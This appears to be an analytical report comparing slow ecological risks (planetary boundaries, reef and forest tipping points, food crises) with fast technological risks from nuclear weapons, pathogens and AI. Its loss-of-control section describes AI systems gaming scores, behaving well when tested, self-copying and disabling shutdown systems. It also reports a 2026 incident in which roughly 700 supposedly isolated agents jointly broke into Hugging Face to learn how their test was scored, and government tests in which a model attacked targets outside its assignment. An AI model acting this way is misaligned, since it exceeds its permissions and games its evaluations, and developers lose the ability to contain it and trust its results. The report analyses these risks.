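The fishery's sudden collapse depends largely on the assumption that the fleet takes the same tonnage however few fish remain. If it took a fixed share of the stock instead, the catch would shrink along with the fish, and the stock would settle at a lower level without a sudden fall. Demand for food is closer to the fixed tonnage, since people need about as much to eat after a bad harvest as after a good one. Some systems can also collapse without crossing a fixed threshold, when conditions change too fast for them to keep up.

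### Planetary boundaries

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed a way to track such margins for the whole Earth. They chose nine processes that keep the planet stable, such as the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer, and set a boundary for each. The reference point is the Holocene, the past 11,700 years of fairly steady conditions, during which people developed farming and cities.

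The latest assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2026* by Caesar et al. (2026), used 13 indicators and found seven of the nine boundaries breached, with every breach getting worse, as the Indian magazine Down To Earth reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. It placed climate change, the loss of living nature, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and synthetic chemicals and materials in the high-risk zone. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a middle zone of increasing risk. The ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their global boundaries.

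Counting seven of nine planetary boundaries as breached gives a slight breach the same weight as a large one. The boundary for ocean acidification is 2.86 on a scale of how easily sea creatures can build shells, where lower is worse. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives the present value as 2.85, just past the boundary. The boundary for extinctions is 10 a year per million species, and the present rate is 100.

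Comparisons between years need similar care because each edition rescales its readings. Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* cautions that an indicator can therefore move "because the science moved rather than because the planet did".

Researchers set planetary boundaries as precautions, not as tipping points. Crossing one raises the risk of large and perhaps irreversible change but does not make catastrophe immediate, as NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* explains. In Live Science's *'We're rapidly running out of time'*, Niklas Kitzmann, the lead editor, compared the assessment to a blood test and said that a patient with these results should go straight to intensive care. He may not have meant this, but the comparison also fits because a blood test can show that a patient is seriously ill without giving the odds or date of death.

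The assessment is more informative about resilience. Land and sea have together absorbed about half of the carbon dioxide people have emitted since industrialization. But the land's uptake, excluding direct changes in land use, has been roughly flat since about 2000, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*. Emissions have grown since then, so the land is absorbing a smaller share of them. If its uptake began to fall, the same emissions would cause more warming.

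People can interrupt the chain, as they did with the depletion of the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it, and it has been healing slowly, though the pace has dropped. That case was easier than most because only a few manufacturers made the chemicals and substitutes existed, whereas fossil fuels and farmland have no such simple replacement.

### Reefs, forests and ocean currents

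The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* was the work of 160 scientists from 87 institutions in 23 countries, and its main finding concerned warm-water coral reefs, according to The Independent's *World crosses first major climate tipping point with coral reef collapse*. The scientists put the reefs' tipping point at between 1°C and 1.5°C of warming above the pre-industrial level, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. Warming had already reached about 1.35°C. Even if it stopped at 1.5°C, they considered it more than 99% likely that the reefs would tip, according to Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*.

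Direct observation supports this. Between January 2023 and September 2025, heat severe enough to bleach corals affected about 84% of the world's reef area, in the largest bleaching event on record. Bleached corals can recover, but not if the next heatwave comes too soon.

The press reported a point of no return, but the coral specialists were more careful. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, wrote that not everything was lost and described the decline as a process. They explained that they had made no such announcement in 2023, when warming had already passed 1.2°C, because they had since become more certain that it would soon pass 1.5°C and had watched the bleaching event unfold. The announcement therefore reflected their greater confidence as well as changes in the reefs. Pep Canadell, who heads the Global Carbon Project, acknowledged in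 Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) that scientists disagree about what counts as a tipping point, but he thought the evidence of worsening damage was clear.

Up to a billion people benefit from reefs through food, income or protection from storms. A family that loses its reef fishery may become poorer, move or eat something else, so this figure does not show how many people would die if reefs were lost. The tipping points scientists did not estimate that number.

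The evidence is less direct for the larger systems. The scientists expect parts of the Amazon to change into a different kind of landscape at 1.5°C to 2°C of warming, with deforestation adding to the pressure. They could not exclude that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, had already passed its tipping point, because direct measurements cover too short a time and climate models have known biases. Their statement does not include a probability. The risk still deserves attention because a collapse would bring much harsher winters to north-western Europe, disrupt the West African monsoon and reduce harvests.

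### From a failed ecosystem to a food crisis

In January 2026, British officials tried to trace the chain further, from ecosystems to national security. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* describes a reasonable worst case, which in British risk planning means the worst plausible version of a danger, excluding highly unlikely ones. It is not a central forecast, so an analyst shouldn't compare it with one for AI.

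The officials had high confidence that every critical ecosystem is degrading and on a pathway to collapse. They had low confidence in the timing. For six regions that matter most to Britain, they saw a "realistic possibility", defined as roughly 40% to just under 50%, that collapse would start from these dates:

| Ecosystem | Collapse could start | Time the change would take | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
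| Coral reefs, South East Asia | From 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Himalayas | From 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal forests, Russia and Canada | From 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Mangroves, South East Asia | From 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | From 2050 | 50 to 100 years | Low |
| Congo Basin | From 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

For a comparison over a century, the third column matters more than the starting dates, which news reports tend to repeat. If the Amazon began to collapse in 2050, the change would finish between 2100 and 2150. Some of the harm would come after the comparison period ends in 2126, and people would have decades to respond to the rest.

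The Amazon estimate also depends on future choices. The officials thought collapse was likely once people had cleared 20% to 25% of the forest, in combination with warming and fires, and estimated that 17% had already been cleared. Deforestation in the Brazilian part has since fallen for a fourth year in a row, according to Daily Sabah's *7 climate indicators hit records as global warming speeds up*. Slower clearing still moves the forest toward the threshold, just as the fish stock keeps nearing its own when losses shrink to half a unit a year, and further warming could lower the forest's threshold.

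The officials consulted 81 experts, who voted on which features make an ecosystem's collapse dangerous for Britain. Seventy chose the scale of the impact and 35 chose the speed of collapse. The published method describes no such vote on these dates or on the chance of war.

The assessment's best example of how damage spreads is the Russian harvest of 2010. Heat, drought and fire destroyed 17% of the wheat crop in an unprecedented summer. Russia then banned wheat exports, and international prices rose sharply. More people in Britain turned to food banks, and poverty and unrest grew in countries such as Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique. The officials called this one of many factors in the Arab Spring of 2011, the series of uprisings across the Middle East and North Africa.

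Weather caused the crop to fail, but much of the shock spread abroad because the government banned exports. Export bans are an obvious way for a state to protect its own people, but they remove grain from the world market just when other countries need it. An ecologist who predicted the failed harvest could still misjudge the crisis without anticipating the ban.

Crop failures can also lead to migration. A fungal disease ruined many Central American coffee farms between 2012 and 2014 and, by some estimates, displaced 373,000 people. These cases involved one crop or one country at a time, but in the officials' worst case, two or more of the world's main farming regions fail together. They thought this would almost certainly raise food prices significantly. Britain imports 40% of its food, and they thought it was unlikely to be able to keep its food supply secure if ecosystem collapse led states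 to compete for food.

Their confidence falls with each step in the chain, from high for the biological and physical damage to moderate for the human costs and lower for the security risks. They judge instability, migration and conflict likely, but do not estimate how many people would die or claim that civilization would fall.

### The dispute over the worst outcomes

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that the possibility of climate change causing worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction is dangerously underexplored. In their view, climate science has concentrated on the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C and 2°C targets and has studied warming of 3°C or more too little, given its likelihood. They proposed research on mass extinction, how warming could kill large numbers of people, and how one failure could set off others.

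"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, gives four reasons to take the risk of a climate catastrophe seriously. Changes in climate have contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to past mass extinctions. Warming could trigger other disasters, such as war. It could also weaken societies through many smaller stresses at once, and it could leave them less able to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear exchange.

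Matthew Burgess and co-authors replied that catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They objected that climate research already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, so extreme futures receive too much attention. Overstating the danger is also harmful if it distorts policy or persuades people that nothing can help. Kemp and co-authors answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

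The two sides are partly counting different things. A study that runs a crop model under very high emissions adds to the literature on extreme warming, which supports Burgess. But it usually estimates only the lost yield and leaves out how governments, traders and hungry people would respond, which supports Kemp. More crop-model runs would not fill that gap, but studying moderate warming in a badly divided world might, and it would not require an implausible emissions scenario.

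Burgess's argument is stronger on how to use the results. An analyst cannot infer the probability of the worst case from a scenario that researchers built to explore it. Kemp's call for research is a reason to leave a wide range around the estimate for climate catastrophe, but it is not evidence that the estimate should be high.

### Which links hold

Physical measurements and direct observation support the links from emissions to warming and from warming to the loss of reefs. The links from drought to failed harvests and from failed harvests to higher prices are also well supported, because people have seen them happen repeatedly. Higher prices clearly increase hunger in poor households. Their effect on migration and unrest is plausible and supported by good examples, but other causes are always present, and the size of the effect varies by place.

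The claim that several large ecosystems would collapse at about the same time is weaker. The British officials thought it likely because the ecosystems share causes of collapse and affect one another. That inference is reasonable, but nobody has observed simultaneous collapses on this scale.

Beyond that point, the chain is mostly conjecture. For ecological damage to bring down civilization, harvests would have to fail in several regions for years, trade would have to break down, and states would have to lose the ability to feed and govern their people faster than others could help. There are reasons to doubt each of these steps. Countries keep grain reserves, farmers can change crops, and people could eat some of the grain now fed to animals. Much of the damage would also arrive over decades. But reserves run out after repeated bad years, and export bans can spread quickly between countries.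 Past collapses are a poor guide because those societies were regional and had nothing like modern trade, which can bring relief from far away but can also spread a shortage everywhere.

A collapse would be permanent only if survivors also failed to rebuild for as long as humanity lasted. No one has shown how ecological damage alone would prevent them from rebuilding.

The least likely steps in a causal chain have the most room to change the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 45% chance that major ecosystems start to collapse, a 20% chance that this leads to several years of failed harvests across the world, and a 5% chance that those failures bring down civilization. Multiplying the three gives a 0.45% risk. If ecosystem collapse were certain, the risk would rise only to 1%, but if the last probability were 50%, it would rise to 4.5%. Learning more precisely when reefs and forests will be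 lost would therefore improve the estimate less than learning how states and markets behave when several harvests fail in a row.

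## Tracing how a fast transition becomes a catastrophe

A fast transition could lead to a catastrophe in four main ways:

- Destructive power spreads to many people before defences exist.
- Rivals race each other and cut precautions.
- Developers lose control of systems that act on their own.
- A decisive advantage passes to a few people, who use it to stay in charge.

Disputes over fast technology are mostly about whether the early steps toward catastrophe will happen, since few people doubt that an all-out nuclear war or a highly lethal pandemic would kill enormous numbers. For slower systemic change, the later steps are more uncertain. Scientists can measure a dying reef but can only guess whether dying ecosystems would bring down governments.

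| Mechanism | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power spreads before defences | Scarce materials have held this back | Tools and skills are becoming easier to get | Could supply expertise to people who lack it |
| Rivals cut precautions | Arms race and fear of a first strike | State weapons programmes | Companies and states hurry to deploy |
| Developers lose control | Accidents, but a warhead has no aims | An escaped pathogen copies itself | A system may pursue aims nobody intended |
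| Advantage passes to a few | The United States had a four-year monopoly | Hard to confine to an enemy | Could replace soldiers and officials |

### Destructive power spreads before defences

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Eventually any science student could have built a bomb, and a few people would have used one out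 of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

In this chain, someone makes a discovery, the knowledge spreads too widely to be withdrawn, and the cost and skill required fall until someone willing to use it can. For nuclear weapons, the cost and skill required have not fallen that far. Nine states have them, and experts believe no private group ever has.

Pathogens are more worrying because one release can spread by itself. Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies, each of which takes five moderately skilled people a year to use. He thinks most cities would probably survive if the result is one small nuclear bomb, but he expects civilization to last only a few years if it is a pathogen that can kill billions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens.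 It argues that AI assistants could multiply this number and that the risk would rise in proportion.

The chance of a catastrophe grows in proportion to the number of capable people only while that chance is small. Suppose that one capable person in a million would successfully release a deadly pathogen. With 30,000 capable people, the expected number of releases is 0.03 and the chance of at least one is about 3%. With three million, the expected number is a hundred times higher, at 3, but the chance rises only to 95%.

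The assumption that they would succeed is doubtful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world and sought nuclear and biological weapons. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The cult had motive and money but evidently lacked something else it needed, and AI matters here only if it supplies what was missing. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the AI company Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its judgment leaves open how much the model would help an amateur.

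Some defences would work against many pathogens. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stocks of protective equipment and better systems for spotting new diseases. These need to be in place beforehand, because an outbreak leaves little time. Omicron, a variant of COVID-19, infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Regulators are also short of time. The UN disaster-reduction office warns in *Existential risk and rapid technological change* that those who govern risk are finding it harder to keep up with technology.

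### Rivals race and cut precautions

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb justified the work by the danger that Germany would get one first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Early in the project, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead, for fear of a German monopoly, even if the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. Calculations can also be wrong. Scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15.

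A calculation with assumed numbers shows how racing can leave both sides worse off. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would cost each of them 1,000. If both test their systems thoroughly, each has an even chance of the prize and the risk of disaster is 1%. If only one skips the tests, it wins for certain and the risk is 3%. If both skip them, the chances are even again and the risk is 5%. These are the average results for one company:

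| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company tests | 50 − 10 = 40 | 0 − 30 = −30 |
| Company skips tests | 100 − 30 = 70 | 50 − 50 = 0 |

Each company does better by 30 if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them, and each ends up with 0 instead of 40 and faces five times the risk. If a disaster cost each company more than 2,500, testing would be better whatever the rival did. So a company that doubts the danger will cut precautions even when its rival takes the danger seriously. The table leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a disaster, and a company that ignores them will take more risk than the public would want. Proposals for AI companies to slow down together are attempts to change these payoffs.

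A race can continue after the weapons exist. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after any attack, which made striking first pointless. A technology that made submarines easy to find would remove that protection, and each side might then attack because it feared the other was about to. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

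Hendrycks and colleagues treat the AI race as a separate source of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it as an amplifier that makes the other dangers more likely and more severe. The second approach suits estimating probabilities, because a race kills people only through a weapon, an accident or a system out of control, and counting it separately would count the same deaths twice.

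### Developers lose control

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing out its aims, and it may learn to pursue the score by means they did not want. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming. A system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well until its developers can no longer stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that by the time the developers find out, it could have copied itself many times and broken into the systems meant to shut it down. To cause a global catastrophe, it would still have to overpower the people who control armies, factories and power stations.

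An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about the early steps. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

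The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them. The incident shows that agents can pursue a score in ways their developers did not intend and cooperate on a large scale without permission, and that a leading company can take a week to realize it. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps, because breaking into a company to understand a scoring system falls far short of resisting shutdown or seizing power.

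The UK's AI Security Institute later tested an early version of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the hope that more capable systems will stay within their limits more reliably.

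### A few people gain a decisive advantage

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not turn its lead into permanent rule over the world. AI might be different, partly because it could reduce a ruler's need for other people. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal machines could do this work, so a leader would need far fewer supporters. The leader could also copy the machines unchanged, and their loyalty would not fade as a human supporter's might. If so, a brief advantage could become permanent.

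Faster growth also increases the advantage of a head start. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another on the same path. If industrial output doubles every two years, the leader produces 19% more than its rival. If output doubles every two months, the leader produces eight times as much.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, an argument that *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracted from podcast interviews. The nuclear record partly supports him, since spies sped up the Soviet bomb by only a year or two. But a lead of several years might matter far more if the leader's strength were doubling every few months. Sharing a powerful technology widely makes it harder for a few people to dominate everyone else, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse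 it.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

Stated more exactly, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

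1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's hypothesis covers slow dangers as well as fast ones, so evidence for it is not evidence that fast risks are greater than slow ones. One of his examples is a world where greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three, and millions of people each have a reason to keep emitting a little more.

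Bostrom uses the third feature to argue that reducing the number of dangerous people would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require, because one person might be able to kill a million people, a billion or everyone. Suppose the required number is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in about 7.5% of cases, which is within Bostrom's suggested range of 5% to 10%. By the same reasoning, if AI allowed a hundred times as many people to use the technology, it could change the outcome in up to half the cases.

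Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The hypothesis also has no timeline. The first black ball could be five years away or a thousand, so the hypothesis alone gives an analyst nothing definite to add to an estimate for this century. A long history of invention without a black ball suggests that they are rare, but it doesn't settle the matter, because only a civilization that had avoided one would be around to notice.

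The image of blind drawing is also misleading, as Bostrom admits. Inventors often have clues about what they will find, and one discovery leads to others. They can try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but many inventors are competing, and they have little reason to agree on the order.

Bostrom's most contentious claim is that a general ability to handle black balls that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would require constant worldwide surveillance. Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about whether he was advocating this or just describing what safety would take. Either way, the surveillance would give its operators enormous power over everyone else, so it could itself cause a catastrophe even if it prevented another. Bostrom says little about these dangers, but he warns readers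 not to infer from this that the objections are weak.

### A century of research in a decade

If AI took over research, many of these inventions might arrive close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is more likely than not. At the time of writing, they estimated that the cost of running an AI system at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the hardware available to run them grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

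Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because easy discoveries run out and people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this and estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require at least 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. Over a decade it grows about ten million-fold, which is about a thousand times the higher requirement.

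That margin is less safe than it looks, because it assumes that thinking can substitute for experiments at some rate, however poor. If a drug needs a two-year trial, a thousand times as much thought will not finish it in a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments and use simulations, and that rapid progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress elsewhere. This is a fair reply about average progress, but a catastrophe depends on progress in particular fields. They expect computational biology to speed up more than drug development. If they are right, people might learn to design pathogens much faster than they could test vaccines.

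The conservative scenario does not require AI to improve itself. A faster scenario depends on a software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, without more hardware. The loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Suppose the first doubling of performance takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, performance doubles ten times in less than four and a half years, about a thousandfold gain. If each takes 25% more time, performance doubles only three times in that period, an eightfold gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at about 50%. Such a loop would still eventually reach a limit.

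An intelligence explosion could force governments to decide about new weapons, automated armies, the control of AI and the rights of digital minds within a few years. Some of these decisions would be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers raised similar concerns about AI-driven research. The Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

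### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, and to change society about as gradually. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of the same work, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Next, some people start to use these products. Finally, organizations, laws and habits adapt.

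Each stage has its own causes of delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better AI would remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology exists and the delay is costly. They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

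They apply the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI system could not obtain a licence, persuade a hospital to reorganize or speed up a clinical trial by rewriting its own software. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

The economic argument is weaker when applied to catastrophes. A bank that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff, but a terrorist does not. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that the two men recognize this and defend their view of misuse separately. They rely on resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They consider keeping AI out of the wrong hands a brittle approach because it depends on a single barrier. That is reasonable, but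 governments have to build the defences first, and the slow institutions that partly explain why the two men expect AI to spread slowly could also delay that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems from outside without first ensuring that the systems share human aims, and that controlling them this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face incident counts against this. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents, and the harm occurred during a company's own testing, before any hospital or bank had to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better isolation is ordinary engineering. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes both the claim about control and the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

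### What the 2026 evidence supports

Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about existential risk from AI mostly agreed about present facts and differed over forecasts and causes. Narayanan and Kapoor have found more disagreement about the present, particularly over how fast people are adopting AI. The two views do lead to some different predictions:

| What to observe | Intelligence explosion | Normal technology |
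|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI abilities | Accelerates as AI does more of the research | May be fast or slow |
| Share of research that AI can direct | Rises until people are no longer the bottleneck | Outside bottlenecks remain |
| Effect on business and the economy | Could be sudden once AI replaces most skilled labour | Gradual, even if abilities grow fast |
| Persuading people to act against their own interest | AI could far exceed trained people | AI has no meaningful lead over trained people |

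AI abilities have grown fast. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse had cited a doubling time of seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires 80% success.

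METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). It warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the top of the curve cannot show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. The tasks themselves are also a problem, since the easiest work to test is often the least like professional work, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal-technology view.

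Broader measures do not yet show an explosion. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. Progress is rapid but fairly steady, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it speed up.

The loop may be starting, judging by the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the company's own models made these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had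 to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all of the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit a pattern in which AI speeds up research without yet supplying the judgement it requires. More AI labour will add less and less if judgement stays scarce, but an important bottleneck will disappear if AI acquires it.

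Evidence from business favours Narayanan and Kapoor. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of software, the field where AI is strongest. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The gain shrank at each later stage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

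Their prediction about persuasion has fared worse. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and giving to charity is not necessarily against a person's interest, so the result does not strictly refute it. But the result makes their confidence that AI will not surpass humans at persuasion harder to defend.

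By October 2026, the normal-technology view described the economy better than it described the laboratories. That gives limited reassurance about catastrophes, because several routes to one start in a laboratory or with a small group of users. The clearest sign of an explosion would be AI abilities growing faster each year without faster growth in computing power. How quickly ordinary firms adopt AI would not be conclusive evidence for or against an explosion.

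## Working out what speed adds to the risk

Fast change is especially dangerous when people can't respond to it in time. An analyst can estimate how much the danger grows while a response is being prepared. Suppose an AI capability doubles every four months, which is close to the 4.2-month doubling time that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for the length of task AI systems complete reliably. If a law takes 24 months to draft, pass and enforce, the capability doubles six times before the law takes effect, reaching 64 times its starting level. Over the same 24 months, warming of 0.25°C a decade adds only 0.05°C.

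A slow hazard can still outpace the response to it, because some responses are slow too. If replacing the world's energy systems takes 30 years, warming of 0.25°C a decade would add 0.75°C in the meantime. That would bring total warming above 2°C, the top of the estimated tipping range for parts of the Amazon. The assumed rate is slightly low, since *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) cites projections of 0.27°C to 0.36°C a decade.

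| Danger and assumed speed | Response | Assumed time | Change in the meantime |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI capability, doubling every 4 months | A company's emergency repair | 2 weeks | 8% larger |
| AI capability, doubling every 4 months | A new law | 24 months | 64 times larger |
| Warming, 0.25°C a decade | A new law | 24 months | 0.05°C |
| Warming, 0.25°C a decade | New energy systems | 30 years | 0.75°C |

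These figures measure change rather than harm, so an AI system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. The analyst also needs the margin, which is how much further the change can go before it does serious damage. If the margin for warming is 0.5°C, it is used up in 20 years, and an energy replacement that starts today finishes ten years late. If the margin for the AI capability is a tenfold increase, it is used up in about 13 months, and the law comes 11 months late. The energy replacement is late by much longer, but by the time it finishes, warming has reached 1.5 times its margin, while the capability has reached more than six times its margin when the law comes.

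Responding sooner also helps more against a danger that keeps doubling. If the law took 12 months instead of 24, the capability would grow 8-fold instead of 64-fold, whereas halving the time for the energy replacement would only halve the added warming. A legislature can do much of its work in advance, although von Neumann thought human reaction times were fixed. For example, it could pass a rule that takes effect as soon as an AI system fails a specified test.

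### Systems that fall behind

In nature, a system can collapse because conditions change too fast, even if it could survive every one of those conditions. This is rate-induced tipping. It differs from the tipping of the overfished stock, which collapsed because the catch passed a fixed limit. The standard model comes from Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*:

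dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here x is the state of the system, λ is an outside condition that rises at a steady rate r, and μ is a positive constant. If λ stopped rising, the system would have a stable resting point at x = −λ − √μ and a threshold at x = −λ + √μ. From below the threshold x would return to the resting point, and from above it x would grow without limit. Every value of λ has a stable resting point, so no particular value causes collapse by itself. But the resting point moves as λ rises, and the system has to follow it.

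To see whether it can, let y = x + λ. Since λ rises at rate r, the equation becomes:

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

If r is less than μ, y can settle at −√(μ − r), so the system follows its resting point at a constant distance. If r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so y keeps rising and the system runs away.

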